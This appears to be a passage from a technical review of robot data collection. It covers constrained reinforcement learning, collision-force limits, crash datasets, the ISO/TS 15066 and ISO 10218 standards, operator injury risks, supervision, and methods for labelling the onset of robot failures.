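In the main experiment, the robot had to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Scripts brought the connector close to its socket, so the policy only had to learn two sideways movements and one rotation. An operator could take over at any moment. Each method had two training runs of three hours, both starting from 20 demonstrations. Stranghöner and colleagues then scored it on 20 test runs without help.

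| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100% | 3.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without operator takeovers | 45% | 7.5 s |
| HIL-SERL, without the scripts | 65% | 7.4 s |
| Human expert steering the robot | 100% | 4.5 s |

The gap between SHaRe-RL and HIL-SERL comes mainly from the scripts, since HIL-SERL had to learn the whole insertion in all six directions of motion. Two training runs per method are also too few to measure the gap precisely. Stranghöner and colleagues did not train a version of SHaRe-RL without the adaptive limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the limit prevented.

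### Collisions elsewhere on the arm

Limits on the gripper's target don't prevent the robot's elbow from hitting a nearby bottle. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, address these collisions without covering the arm in sensors. Their software calculates how the arm's momentum should change given its motor torques, and attributes any difference from the actual change to an outside force. The software then subtracts the expected force on the gripper, which a wrist sensor measures.

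A seven-joint arm can move its elbow while the gripper stays in place, and the controller normally uses this freedom to hold a preferred posture. When the remaining torque at any joint exceeds 1.5 newton metres, the controller switches to a contact mode, in which it stops holding that posture in the direction of the collision. The elbow then gives way while the gripper continues its task.

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to wipe ink off a whiteboard and transferred it to a real Franka arm. When they put an unfamiliar piece of black styrofoam on the board, the policy swung the arm to the right, into a plastic bottle that someone was holding. The robot's controller kept the estimated contact torque below 5 newton metres, compared with 10 for a controller that considered only the gripper. A force gauge held in the same place measured about a third as much force as it did with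 the gripper-only controller. This shows that the controller can reduce the force of a collision caused by a policy's mistake on a real robot. But it was a single staged collision, and a robot that explores for hours may get its elbow wedged in ways the test did not cover.

### Geometric rules from one demonstration

HIL-SERL needs a person to watch the robot and take over when it strays or gets stuck. AutoSERL replaces that person with rules about distance. Liu and colleagues record one demonstration that keeps clear of obstacles, and mark two points on it: a safe place to retreat to, and a later point at which the gripper is in stable contact with the object. During training, the software applies three rules:

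- If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point on a moving stretch of the demonstration, the software steers it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards along the path.
- If the gripper has advanced less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps and is between the two marked points, the software treats it as stuck. It moves the gripper to the safe point and replays the demonstration up to the point of contact.
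- Once the policy completes a run with fewer than ten corrections, the software switches the corrections off for the rest of training.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks with two different robot arms, including inserting a USB plug, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test runs on every task. With the same training time and 20 demonstrations, SERL succeeded in 20 of 50 runs on the USB plug and between 0 and 6 of 50 on each of the other tasks. The objects stayed in fixed positions, which suits a method that follows a single path.

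When Liu and colleagues kept the steering rule but removed the recovery rule, training went worse than with plain SERL. They attribute this to the steering, which can lead the robot into near-failures that it then has no good way to escape. Leaving the corrections on throughout training also hurt performance, which on the drawer task peaked and then declined as the policy came to rely on the corrections.

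These rules use only the gripper's position. If the socket is a few millimetres higher than it was in the demonstration, the gripper can stay on the recorded path and press too hard. The rules therefore complement a force limit but cannot replace it.

### Making the force limit an input to the policy

When the controller has a fixed force limit, the policy usually has to learn by trial and error how hard it can push. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) give the policy the force limit as an input, so the same policy can work gently on one part and faster on another. They tested the method only in simulation, with a robot that pushes a peg into a tilted hole.

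The policy outputs a stiffness setting, an insertion speed and small corrections to a planned path. The controller keeps the stiffness within a permitted range, whatever value the policy outputs. The force limit is not guaranteed, because the force also depends on friction and misalignment. Training only penalises the policy for approaching or exceeding that limit.

Across five policies trained from scratch, an average of 85.8% of runs completed the insertion without exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed, medium stiffness. Giving the policy the limit as an input accounted for little of this improvement, since a version without that input reached 82.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The input mattered more when the limit was strict. At 6.5 newtons, the lowest limit used in training, the policy stayed within the limit in 36.9% of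 runs with the input and 3.1% without it. At 5.5 newtons it never stayed within the limit, although it still completed most of the insertions.

A robot exploring on real hardware could not rely on a policy that breaks its limit this often, so He and Deng's method would need a separate hard limit. Their simulation has a crude one, which ends a run if the force reaches 75 newtons.

### What tight limits keep out of the data

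Every limit that prevents damage also keeps examples of that damage out of the data. Suppose a cable breaks at 15 newtons and the controller never pushes with more than 10. A thousand runs would show only that the cable survives 10 newtons, and the results would be the same if it broke at 11 or at 100. More runs under the same limit wouldn't narrow this range. A speed cap can likewise keep the hard yank that spills the sweets out of the data.

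The limits also enlarge the unsafe set, because they remove some actions that could prevent a violation. A gripper with a low force limit may let a mug slip when a firmer grip would have held it. Data collected under tight limits therefore describe the boundary of the unsafe set for the restricted robot, and that boundary may move if someone later relaxes the limits.

A force threshold that ends runs early can distort the data, just as an operator can by stopping a failing run too soon. Stranghöner and colleagues note that large contact forces cut episodes short and bias which trajectories the robot collects, so later parts of the task appear too rarely in the data.

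Constrained exploration produces many jams, misses and gentle collisions, which are useful for learning to recover. In SHaRe-RL, the operator can also deliberately cause rare failures during training so that the policy practises getting out of them. But a plug jammed at 5 newtons is a much milder failure than a cracked socket.

Looser limits bring the robot closer to the boundary, but they don't always help it learn the task. Liu and colleagues varied the distance at which AutoSERL corrects the gripper and found that 2 cm worked better than either 5 mm or 4 cm. At 5 mm, AutoSERL made so many corrections that the robot explored too little, and at 4 cm it gave too little guidance. They measured task success, and the best setting for learning where damage begins could well be different.

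A more deliberate approach is to raise one limit in steps, using inexpensive copies of the object. If a paper cup survives repeated squeezes at 6 and 8 newtons but collapses at 10, its boundary for that grip lies between 8 and 10 newtons. Testing all three settings gives more information about the boundary than any number of squeezes at 6 newtons. He and Deng chose their force limits in a similar way. They ran 21 simulated insertions at each of three stiffness settings, recorded the highest force in each run, and set a range of limits around those values.

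Using separate limits to define a violation and to stop the robot also helps. In He and Deng's simulation, a run continues after the force passes the task's limit of 6.5 to 9 newtons, so the excess is recorded. A laboratory could do the same on a real arm by marking any force above 5 newtons as a violation but stopping the run only at 15, if the object is cheap and the arm can take the load.

Finally, the recording has to include both the policy's request and the controller's action. If the policy requests a target 5 cm below the table and the software moves it to 5 mm, a file with only the request makes a dangerous command look harmless. A model trained on that file could learn that such commands are safe, which would be false on any robot without the same limit. A file with only the corrected target omits the policy's mistake. He and Deng store the requested stiffness, the corrected stiffness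 and the resulting force separately, and the same practice would suit position targets on a real robot.

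## What can be broken, and who can be hurt, during collection?

Loosening a force limit to find out where damage begins means accepting some damage. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the robot can reach. A crushed paper cup costs almost nothing to replace, but the same motion can tear a gripper or trap the hand of the person who placed the cup.

### Wear, breakage and falls

Most damage to a robot arm builds up gradually. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but its heat grows with the square of the current, so pushing twice as hard produces four times as much heat. When a plug jams against the rim of a socket, the motors keep pushing and heating up even though the arm isn't moving. Many robots shut down when a motor gets too hot, which protects the motor but ends the run early.

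Collisions strain the gears in a robot's joints. A joint typically has a small, fast motor and gears that reduce its speed. With a 100 to 1 reduction, the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor is 10,000 times larger when measured at the joint, so a rotor with an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m² acts like a 1.6 kg weight mounted 25 cm from the joint. When the gripper hits a table, the force that stops the rotor passes through the gear teeth.

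Cables that run through the joints bend with every movement and eventually break. Soft finger pads tear on sharp edges or lose their grip, so a squeeze that held a mug in the first week may let it slip in the sixth. Unless someone logs each change of pads, the two runs look like contradictory evidence about the same action.

Robot-learning papers seldom report repair rates, downtime or the cost of breakages, so it is hard to estimate what a thousand deliberate collisions with a research arm would cost. Lost recording time may well cost more than the parts. Encord, a company that records robot movements and sells the data, charges clients up to $1,000 an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times. If a rig produces one hour of saleable data per working hour, a repair that takes an eight-hour day costs up to $8,000 in lost sales, far more than a set of finger pads.

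In the same report, Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms for Encord, pours coffee hundreds of times. He often spills it, and when he does, he deletes the recording. Someone has to clean up the spill either way, so keeping the recording would provide data for very little extra work.

Legged robots can also fall over. 1X's humanoid Neo weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and is 5 feet 6 inches tall. If its centre of mass drops by 70 cm in a fall, the robot and whatever it hits have to absorb about 200 joules. That is roughly 2,000 times the energy in the earlier arm example, a 3 kg mass moving at 25 cm per second. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reported that a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. Laboratories often hang a walking robot from an overhead frame during early trials, which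 prevents the damage but also keeps the last part of the fall out of the data.

### Crashing a drone 11,500 times

One way to avoid costly damage is to use an expendable robot. For *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone solely to collide with objects. It collided 11,500 times at 20 indoor sites.

The drone took off from a random spot, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. Software that tracked its position by camera then guided it back to the start, and it set off in another direction. This repeated until the drone could not recover from a crash. The flights took just over 40 hours in total, with a collision about every 12.5 seconds.

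The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby model with a hull that protects the rotors in a collision. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so Gandhi and colleagues considered the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible. The low cost came more from the replaceable hull than from gentle crashes. A drone of about 400 g flying at one metre per second carries 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, twice as much as the slow-moving arm above. Robot arms could similarly have cheap fingers that snap off before the wrist takes the load.

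Gandhi and colleagues chose random flights because a human pilot's intuition would have influenced the choice of crashes. They then let a partly trained policy steer and recorded more crashes. This second batch addresses the problem with staged errors discussed earlier, because these crashes all came from the policy's own mistakes.

The researchers trained a neural network on these recordings to predict from a camera image whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. In flight, the network made this prediction for the whole image and for its left and right portions, and the drone turned towards the side rated safer. The researchers tested the drone five times in each of six indoor environments, two of which had also appeared in the training data. Its average distance before a collision ranged from 22 to 115 metres across the environments, about two to nine times as far as a policy that estimated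 distances from the image. People steering by joystick, using only the drone's camera, flew further in four of the environments but less far in the two hallway tests.

These results show that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles mostly from its own crashes, but not how much the crashes contributed, because the distance-estimating policy used a different model trained on different data. A closer test would be to train the same network on flights that all stopped short of the wall.

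Later work learned more from each crash or avoided crashing altogether. *Collision Replay* (2021) predicts how far away the next collision is, whereas the 2017 network learned only to tell near from far. It also did slightly better than a re-creation of the older method at telling near from far, at all four distances tested. For *FPV-CRASH* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 526 crashes from about 40 YouTube compilations, so they did not have to break any drones. Their model finds the moment of impact in a finished video, with an average error of 0.56 seconds.

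The found footage does not include the pilot's commands, though, so a policy cannot learn from it which action caused a crash. The dataset also leaves out crashes whose impact is too unclear to verify, and compilation makers presumably pick the most spectacular crashes. Some clips may show identifiable people, private property or injuries, and the researchers release links and timings instead of the videos.

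### Who is within reach of the robot

A factory robot normally repeats a tested program behind a fence, and people enter after it has stopped. During data collection, the policy is unfinished, people reach into the workspace after almost every run, and some of the errors are intentional. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the new non-profit Physical AI Safety Institute, puts typical published success rates for finished models at 80 to 90% in controlled tests. The failures range from freezing to breaking an object or hitting a person, and a policy early in its training will usually fail more often.

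Operators are safest when they can control the robot from a distance, for example with a headset or a second arm from across the room. They are at greater risk when they stand beside the robot to see better, or move around in a motion-capture suit while the robot copies every movement.

The person who resets the scene is more exposed to injury, because they reach into the space where the gripper has just been. In DROID, a collector might have to do this up to 100 times in one scene. The operator and the resetter are often the same person. At Encord, an operator scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, walks back to the controls and steers the robot arms to tidy up. If the software starts the next run too early, or a policy restarts by itself, the arms move while that person is still at the desk.

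Bystanders are further away but less prepared. A colleague who walks past may not know whether the arm has finished or is only pausing between actions, and has no stop button within reach.

Collecting data in someone's home also puts residents at risk, who may include children and people too frail to step aside quickly. The operator may be in another country. The Los Angeles Times describes a humanoid from Gatsby, a San Francisco company, that cleaned a US home while an operator in Mexico controlled it. A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, and a slow connection delays every correction. Encord avoids the risk to residents by recording in a furnished replica of a home, with a living room, kitchen and bathroom.

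Kojima and colleagues note that in a closed laboratory or factory, pressing the emergency stop is generally enough to end an incident. In a home, people still have to deal with the injured person, the broken object and the stopped robot.

### How pain tests became force limits

Robots that share a space with people often rely on power and force limiting. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that this approach allows the moving robot to touch a person, on purpose or by accident, but keeps the force and pressure below levels expected to cause injury.

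The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them largely to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there applied slowly increasing pressure to 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Earlier German recommendations on minor injuries provided other reference values. Because the limits are based on the onset of pain, they should generally be lower than the forces that cause lasting injury.

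The volunteers experienced slow, sustained pressure, but an arm that swings into someone causes a short impact first. People tolerate short loads better, so ISO/TS 15066 generally doubles the limit for contacts shorter than half a second. The limit for a hand is 140 newtons of sustained force and 280 in a brief impact. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, with no increase for impacts.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. Let $m_R$ be the moving mass of the robot, $m_H$ the mass of the body part, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue and $v$ the speed at which they meet. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. At that moment, conservation of momentum puts the stored energy at $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where

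$$\mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Setting this equal to $F^2/2k$, as before, gives the peak force and the highest safe speed:

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

This is the formula used earlier for an arm hitting a fixed surface, except that the arm now hits a body part that can move away. If a table behind the body part stops it from moving, $\mu$ becomes the robot's full moving mass and the force increases.

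The table below applies the formula at 25 cm per second. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and the head 4.4 kg, with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre for both the hand and face. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its payload, so an empty arm with 18 kg of moving parts counts as 9 kg. The 3 kg column is for a much lighter arm.

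| Contact | Sustained limit | Brief limit | Peak, 3 kg arm | Peak, 9 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 140 N | 280 N | 48 N | 51 N |
| Hand, pinned against a table | 140 N | 280 N | 119 N | 205 N |
| Face, free to move | 65 N | No extra allowance | 91 N | 118 N |

The controller described earlier held the arm's steady push to 10 newtons, far below every limit in the table. But if the same arm hit someone's face, the impact would exceed the limit even with the lighter mass. Slowing the arm to 10 cm per second reduces the impact force in the 9 kg case to 47 newtons. Protecting a resetter who leans in to pick something up therefore requires limiting the arm's speed as well as its steady push.

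Protecting a pinned hand requires both kinds of limit. The 205-newton peak is acceptable only if the force falls below 140 newtons within half a second, and the limit on the steady push makes it fall. Without that limit, a robot with a spring stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a target 7 cm beyond the hand would keep pressing on the hand with 140 newtons.

Force limits are sufficient only if the contact is reasonably blunt. If the gripper is holding scissors, a force of ten newtons through a tip of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure it would over a square centimetre. ISO/TS 15066 therefore also limits pressure. Whether it is safe to work beside the robot can depend on which object it has picked up.

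### Where the limits are least certain

ISO/TS 15066 states that its values rest on limited data. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, so the limits are a poor guide for a toddler or a frail resident. The specification is also vague about trapped body parts. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification lowers the permitted force in sustained contact but doesn't change its collision model, and they recommend the version of the model in which the body part cannot recoil.

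The estimate of the robot's mass can also be wrong. An arm's effective mass in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of impact, so estimating it as half the moving mass can give a value that is too high or too low. An overestimate slows the robot unnecessarily, while an underestimate permits an unsafe speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the basic method exceeds the contact limits for heavy robots.

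ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the robot and the person don't bounce apart after a collision, which is rarely true. Zanella and colleagues show that the speed limit holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

### What the standards now require

ISO published new editions of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its use in a workplace. Part 2 now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues say the core methods and limits are unchanged. The new edition also now applies the term "collaborative" only to particular applications, not to robots themselves, so an arm sold as safe around people may still be unsafe when it is holding scissors.

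IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the relevant committees, lists some of the required safety functions:

- An emergency stop has to end all hazardous functions of the machine.
- A protective stop does the same for the functions that a safety device controls, for example when someone crosses a light beam.
- A reduced-speed function has to keep the robot at or below 250 mm per second, the speed used in the table above.
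- An enabling function, which lets the robot move only while a person holds a switch, is required under certain conditions.

The standard also sets how reliable each function must be. By default, the protective stop must be more reliable than the emergency stop, probably because it acts automatically and people depend on it routinely. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

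On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards. Robots and installations that comply with them are now presumed to meet the corresponding safety requirements of EU machinery law.

The standard does not cover all data collection. The scope published by ISO (2025) excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public. It is less clear whether the standard covers teleoperated arms. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), gives teleoperated manipulators as an example of non-industrial robots, but ISO's own list of exclusions does not mention them.

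There is still no finished standard specifically for humanoids. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, points out in a report on humanoids that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. Cutting power is the usual response to danger, but it can create a new hazard by making a robot that balances actively fall over.

ISO is drafting a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. The draft covers only workplaces where public access is restricted, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. For both reasons, it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers through a home to collect data. A second part of the standard will cover how companies set up and use these robots.

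*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that current research lags in adopting key safety standards.

### Injuries and strain on record

Most public accounts of accidents during collection are news reports and videos. ZDNet Korea's *훈련 받다 사람 급소 걷어찬 휴머노이드 로봇* describes a widely shared video of a Unitree G1, a humanoid that sells for about $13,000, training under remote control. The operator was performing martial-arts moves in a small space beside the robot, which copied each one. When he turned slightly and kicked hard, the robot kicked too and hit him in the groin. He sank to the floor in pain, and the robot copied that movement too. The robot followed its commands correctly throughout, so preventing the injury required more distance between it and the operator rather than a better policy.

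A video like this shows how an injury can happen but not how often. To estimate the rate of injuries or near-misses, someone would have to log each one, along with the hours of collection.

Operators can also be hurt without any collision. Flores can spend an eight-hour working day pouring the same cup of coffee. He told the Los Angeles Times that the repetition "can cause some discomfort", although he gets used to it.

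People who recorded data for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, have made more serious claims. Four people told Business Insider that the work could take a physical toll. One former worker alleged that an unbalanced backpack of equipment injured their back, causing sharp pain and a loss of feeling in one leg, and that they then went on medical leave. Workers also said that they had seen colleagues injure their backs and necks, and that long sessions in a headset with a poor picture caused severe motion sickness. These are the workers' allegations, not medical or official findings.

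Tesla's recruitment terms confirm that the job was strenuous: applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day and carry up to 30 pounds (14 kg), according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Pays $48 an Hour for Motion Capture to Develop Humanoid Robot* (2024). Some of this work recorded people's own movements, without a robot, so the back injuries are weak evidence about the risks of sitting at a pair of leader arms. The motion sickness is more relevant to teleoperation.

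Strain can also affect the recordings, because a tired operator reacts more slowly and steers less precisely. This matters most in runs meant to stop just short of a violation. Short shifts and a change of task would protect both the operator and the data, though researchers would need to log the time since the last break to measure the effect.

### Barriers, switches and supervisors

Distance is the most dependable protection because it works even when the policy, the software and the operator all fail. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) summarises the two main standards for it. ISO 13857 sets the height and position of fences so that nobody can reach over or around them. ISO 13855 covers light curtains and laser scanners, which detect a person and stop the machine, and must be far enough from the robot for it to stop in time. Someone walking at 1.6 metres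 per second covers 80 cm in half a second, so if the scanner and arm together need half a second, the scanner must detect the person at least 80 cm away, plus a margin for an outstretched hand.

If opening a gate stops the robot, resetting a scene for 100 runs can mean up to 100 stops and restarts, and people will be tempted to disable the gate. Doing some of the resetting from outside, for example with a sliding tray or a string attached to the object, can reduce the number of stops.

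Another option is to slow the robot only when someone is near. Power and force limiting alone keeps the robot slow even in an empty room, because it treats contact as always possible. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes earlier systems that limit force when a person is close and monitor distance when the person is further away. For data collection, this would permit fast and forceful runs, including a hard yank, while the resetter is out of reach.

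An enabling switch suits the operator better than the resetter. The usual design has three positions and lets the robot move only in the middle one, so the robot stops if the operator lets go or clenches the hand in panic. Many teleoperation programs similarly let the robot follow the controller only while the operator holds a button. But an ordinary game controller and its software have not gone through the reliability checks that a safety switch requires.

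An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the problem and reaching the button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels another 25 cm before it begins to stop. Pressing the button can end a crush or prevent a second collision, but it will often be too late to prevent the first. The button works best alongside the automatic limits.

Cutting the power is also the wrong response for some robots. An arm without brakes can drop what it is holding, and a balancing humanoid can collapse on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's center of mass, so it falls a shorter distance if it then loses power.

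Teams collecting data also have to decide how many robots one person can watch. In AutoRT, an early large-scale project that Google DeepMind described in 2024, each person supervised three to five mobile robots, kept them all in sight and had a physical switch to deactivate them. Language models proposed tasks for the fleet, which recorded about 77,000 runs in office buildings over seven months, some under teleoperation and some autonomously. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and written rules instructed the language models not to propose tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects.

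AutoRT shows that this arrangement works for ordinary tasks, but not that supervising five robots is as safe as supervising one. A supervisor who divides attention equally among five robots watches each for 12 seconds in every minute. For the other 48 seconds, safety depends on the force threshold, which doesn't detect a slow spill or a person about to walk into the arm's path. The Los Angeles Times describes a newer facility where Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. Remote operators can steer the robots, but freeing a trapped hand still requires someone on site.

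Intentional failures need closer supervision than AutoRT used. A supervisor who expects the robot to knock over a cup may hesitate when it then hits something else. It makes sense to assign one person to each robot for these runs, and to agree beforehand which error the robot will make and when the supervisor will stop it. The person who sets out the cup should confirm that they are out of the robot's reach before anyone starts the run.

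## How are recordings labelled as safe, unsafe or near-failure?

Even when the robot's dropping a cup is planned, someone still has to decide which part of the recording is unsafe. This means choosing whether to label the whole run or each frame, whether to grade severity, and which moment counts as the start of the failure.

### One slipping cup, several labels

Suppose an arm lifts a cup and drops it during a 10-second run recorded at 15 frames a second. The constraint is that the cup must not hit the table.

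- At 3.0 seconds, the gripper closes too loosely.
- At 5.0 seconds, with the cup 20 cm above the table, it starts to slip. A firmer grip would still hold it.
- At 5.6 seconds, the cup is sliding too fast for the fingers to tighten in time.
- At 5.8 seconds, it leaves the fingers.
- At 6.0 seconds, it hits the table and breaks. The arm carries on empty until the operator stops the run.

| Labelling scheme | Label | Frames marked, of 150 |
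|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole run | Unsafe, with no time given | 150, if training copies the label to every frame |
| Each frame, from the original mistake | Unsafe from 3.0 s | 105 |
| Each frame, graded by severity | Slipping from 5.0 s, falling from 5.8 s, broken from 6.0 s | 75 |
| Each frame, from the point of no return | Unsafe from 5.6 s | 66 |
| Each frame, from the visible harm | Unsafe from 6.0 s | 60 |

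The point of no return, where the run enters the unsafe set, is the hardest moment to label. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues manually labelled the images that showed a constraint violation and used software to infer the earlier point of no return.

Labelling the original mistake helps explain what went wrong. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of a failure as the earliest deviation from which the run never returns to a successful course. In one of its recordings, the gripper releases too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. *FailPatch* (2026) similarly prompts a vision-language model to mark the first visible wrong action instead of the moment when failure is irreversible. For safety training, though, this onset can be much too early. In the cup example, it would label as unsafe 39 frames in which the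 robot could still have saved the cup.

An annotator who is unsure of the exact frame can mark an interval. Li and colleagues asked for the earliest frame at which the failure might have begun and the frame by which it had certainly happened. For the cup, that interval could be 3.0 to 5.8 seconds. They also accepted "uncertain" as an answer. The prompt in *WorldGuide* (2026) requires a vision-language model to return one time to a tenth of a second, even when the moment is somewhat ambiguous, so a guess is recorded with the same precision as a clear observation.

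Now suppose the gripper tightens at 5.3 seconds and the cup stays put. This is a near-failure, but every yes-or-no scheme in the table could label the whole run safe. Dong and colleagues' definition also gives the run no onset, because the robot corrected its mistake. *FailPatch* partly solves this by marking a successful run as unreliable if it contains a visible problem such as a collision or a retry. *FailureGen* (2026) labels recovery intervals separately from failures.

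A middle grade for the whole run could also capture near-failures, but labellers may rarely use it. In ArmnetBench, Selvaraj and colleagues included a "suboptimal" grade between success and failure, but only 106 policy runs (3.4%) received it, all from four tasks. Ye and colleagues recommend recording what preceded a failure, when it began, its cause, and any recovery. Storing the times of the slip, release and impact separately would let researchers apply any of the schemes later.

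### How well do people agree?

People can agree closely on when a failure starts if they have specific rules. Dong and colleagues built FailTime, a dataset of 1,539 short runs, mostly relabelled from ViFailback, and 100 longer ones. Six annotators watched the video alongside the robot's motion data and followed a separate rule for marking the start of each of ten failure types. Their times differed by an average of 50 milliseconds, less than one frame at 15 frames a second, and their average agreement on the failure type was 0.94 out of 1. The work took over 120 hours, or more than four minutes per run.

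This agreement shows that the rules are easy to apply consistently, but not that the marked moment is the right one for safety. Two people can agree exactly on when a gripper opened and both be wrong about whether the robot could still have prevented the spill.

Labellers also agree fairly well on the causes of failure. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers labelled 30 failed runs without knowing how the system had been configured, and their majority choice matched the original detailed label in 27 cases. But in many datasets only one person labels each recording, so agreement can't be measured. One annotator produced all 756 of Li and colleagues' failure records, and each ArmnetBench label comes from a single operator.

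Comparing labels from two independent sources can at least show which ones need checking. In *PhAIL* (2026), an automatic detector and the operator counted the items the robot handled successfully in each of 995 real runs. The counts matched in 573 runs (58%), and one annotator reviewed the other 422. The disputed runs were messier, with accidental drops and partial successes, so discarding them would remove many of the examples that safety researchers want.

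### Thresholds and vision-language models

A force or position threshold applies the same rule to every frame with almost no effort. In the cup example, the gap between the fingers suddenly shrinks when the cup leaves them, so a position threshold could detect the drop at 5.8 seconds, before the impact. A touch sensor might detect the slip at 5.0 seconds. But a threshold doesn't account for the task. The fingers also close when the gripper puts the cup down and moves away, so a position threshold could mistake this for a drop. Similarly, a force limit gives the same label to a firm push on a plug and an equally hard push on a wine glass.

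Vision-language models can use that context, and they are good at recognising that a short run failed. They are much worse at finding when. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on short runs averaging 12 seconds and long runs averaging 54 seconds:

| Method | Success or failure correct, short runs | Onset within 0.5 s, short runs | Success or failure correct, long runs | Onset within 0.5 s, long runs |
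|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 95.8% | 27.8% | 67% | 8.8% |
| Video and raw motion data | 98.2% | 48.0% | 68% | 24.6% |
| ProTracer | 99.3% | 71.2% | 87% | 40.4% |

ProTracer uses the same model but prepares its input differently. Software reduces the motion data to whether each gripper is opening, closing or still, and whether each arm is moving. It selects video frames around each change in these states and describes the motion between changes in words. The vision-language model then identifies what went wrong. Removing the motion data reduced the share of failure onsets located to within half a second on short runs from 71.2% to 30.8%, while removing the images reduced accuracy on the type of failure from 72.9% to 15.0%.

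ProTracer costs about $0.09 and takes 40 to 60 seconds per run, which makes it practical for labelling large datasets. However, its errors on long runs average four seconds, far too large to locate the point of no return in a fall. It seems better suited to proposing moments for a person to check. *FailureGen* divides the work in a similar way, with models proposing events, separate passes reviewing them, and people receiving the unresolved cases.

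### Harmless anomalies in BotFails

A detector can also learn what normal runs look like and flag anything different. But unusual events are often harmless, such as someone walking past in the background. Rolland and colleagues therefore gave the BotFails dataset two sets of labels, one for all anomalies and another for only those that are real failures. They used a leader arm to record the tasks, which include pouring coffee, sorting screws and soldering.

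Their detector, FIDeL, trains only on successful demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. FIDeL divides each image into patches and stores the average and normal variation of each patch's visual features at every time step. It compares a new image with every stored step, finding the cheapest way to match the two sets of patches. The lowest matching cost is the anomaly score.
2. It compares each patch's score with a threshold for that patch and moment, set using other successful demonstrations. If enough patches exceed their thresholds, it flags an anomaly.
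3. A vision-language model receives the current image, the closest normal image, a heat map of the unusual areas and a description of the task. It decides whether the anomaly is a failure.

When Rolland and colleagues relabelled harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images that the first two steps correctly left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. Adding the third step recovered much of the loss. They report that the full system flagged 85.8% of failures and left 74.8% of other images unflagged. On BotFails, its accuracy was 17.4 points higher than that of existing methods.

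At these rates, FIDeL would still produce many false labels when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 images showed a failure, it would flag about 43 of them and 239 of the other 950, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. It can also miss errors in the order of steps, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because it compares images one at a time.

Dong and colleagues later tested FIDeL's statistical part, without the vision-language model, on their short runs. When set to give few false alarms, it detected 34.7% of failures, and its first alarm came within half a second of the onset in only 0.25% of cases. This is a harsh test for a detector designed to stop a robot, but it shows that an alarm time is a poor substitute for an onset label.

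### Making failures out of successes

Pacaud and colleagues construct failures from successful runs instead of finding them in recordings, so the label is known in advance. In a simulator, they alter the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open or making it miss the object. Real recordings can't be replayed with different actions, so they leave the robot's movements unchanged. They either change the instruction, so that putting a cup on a shelf becomes a failure to put it in a drawer, or replace the final image with the first one, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. They also create faulty plans by changing, removing or reordering steps.

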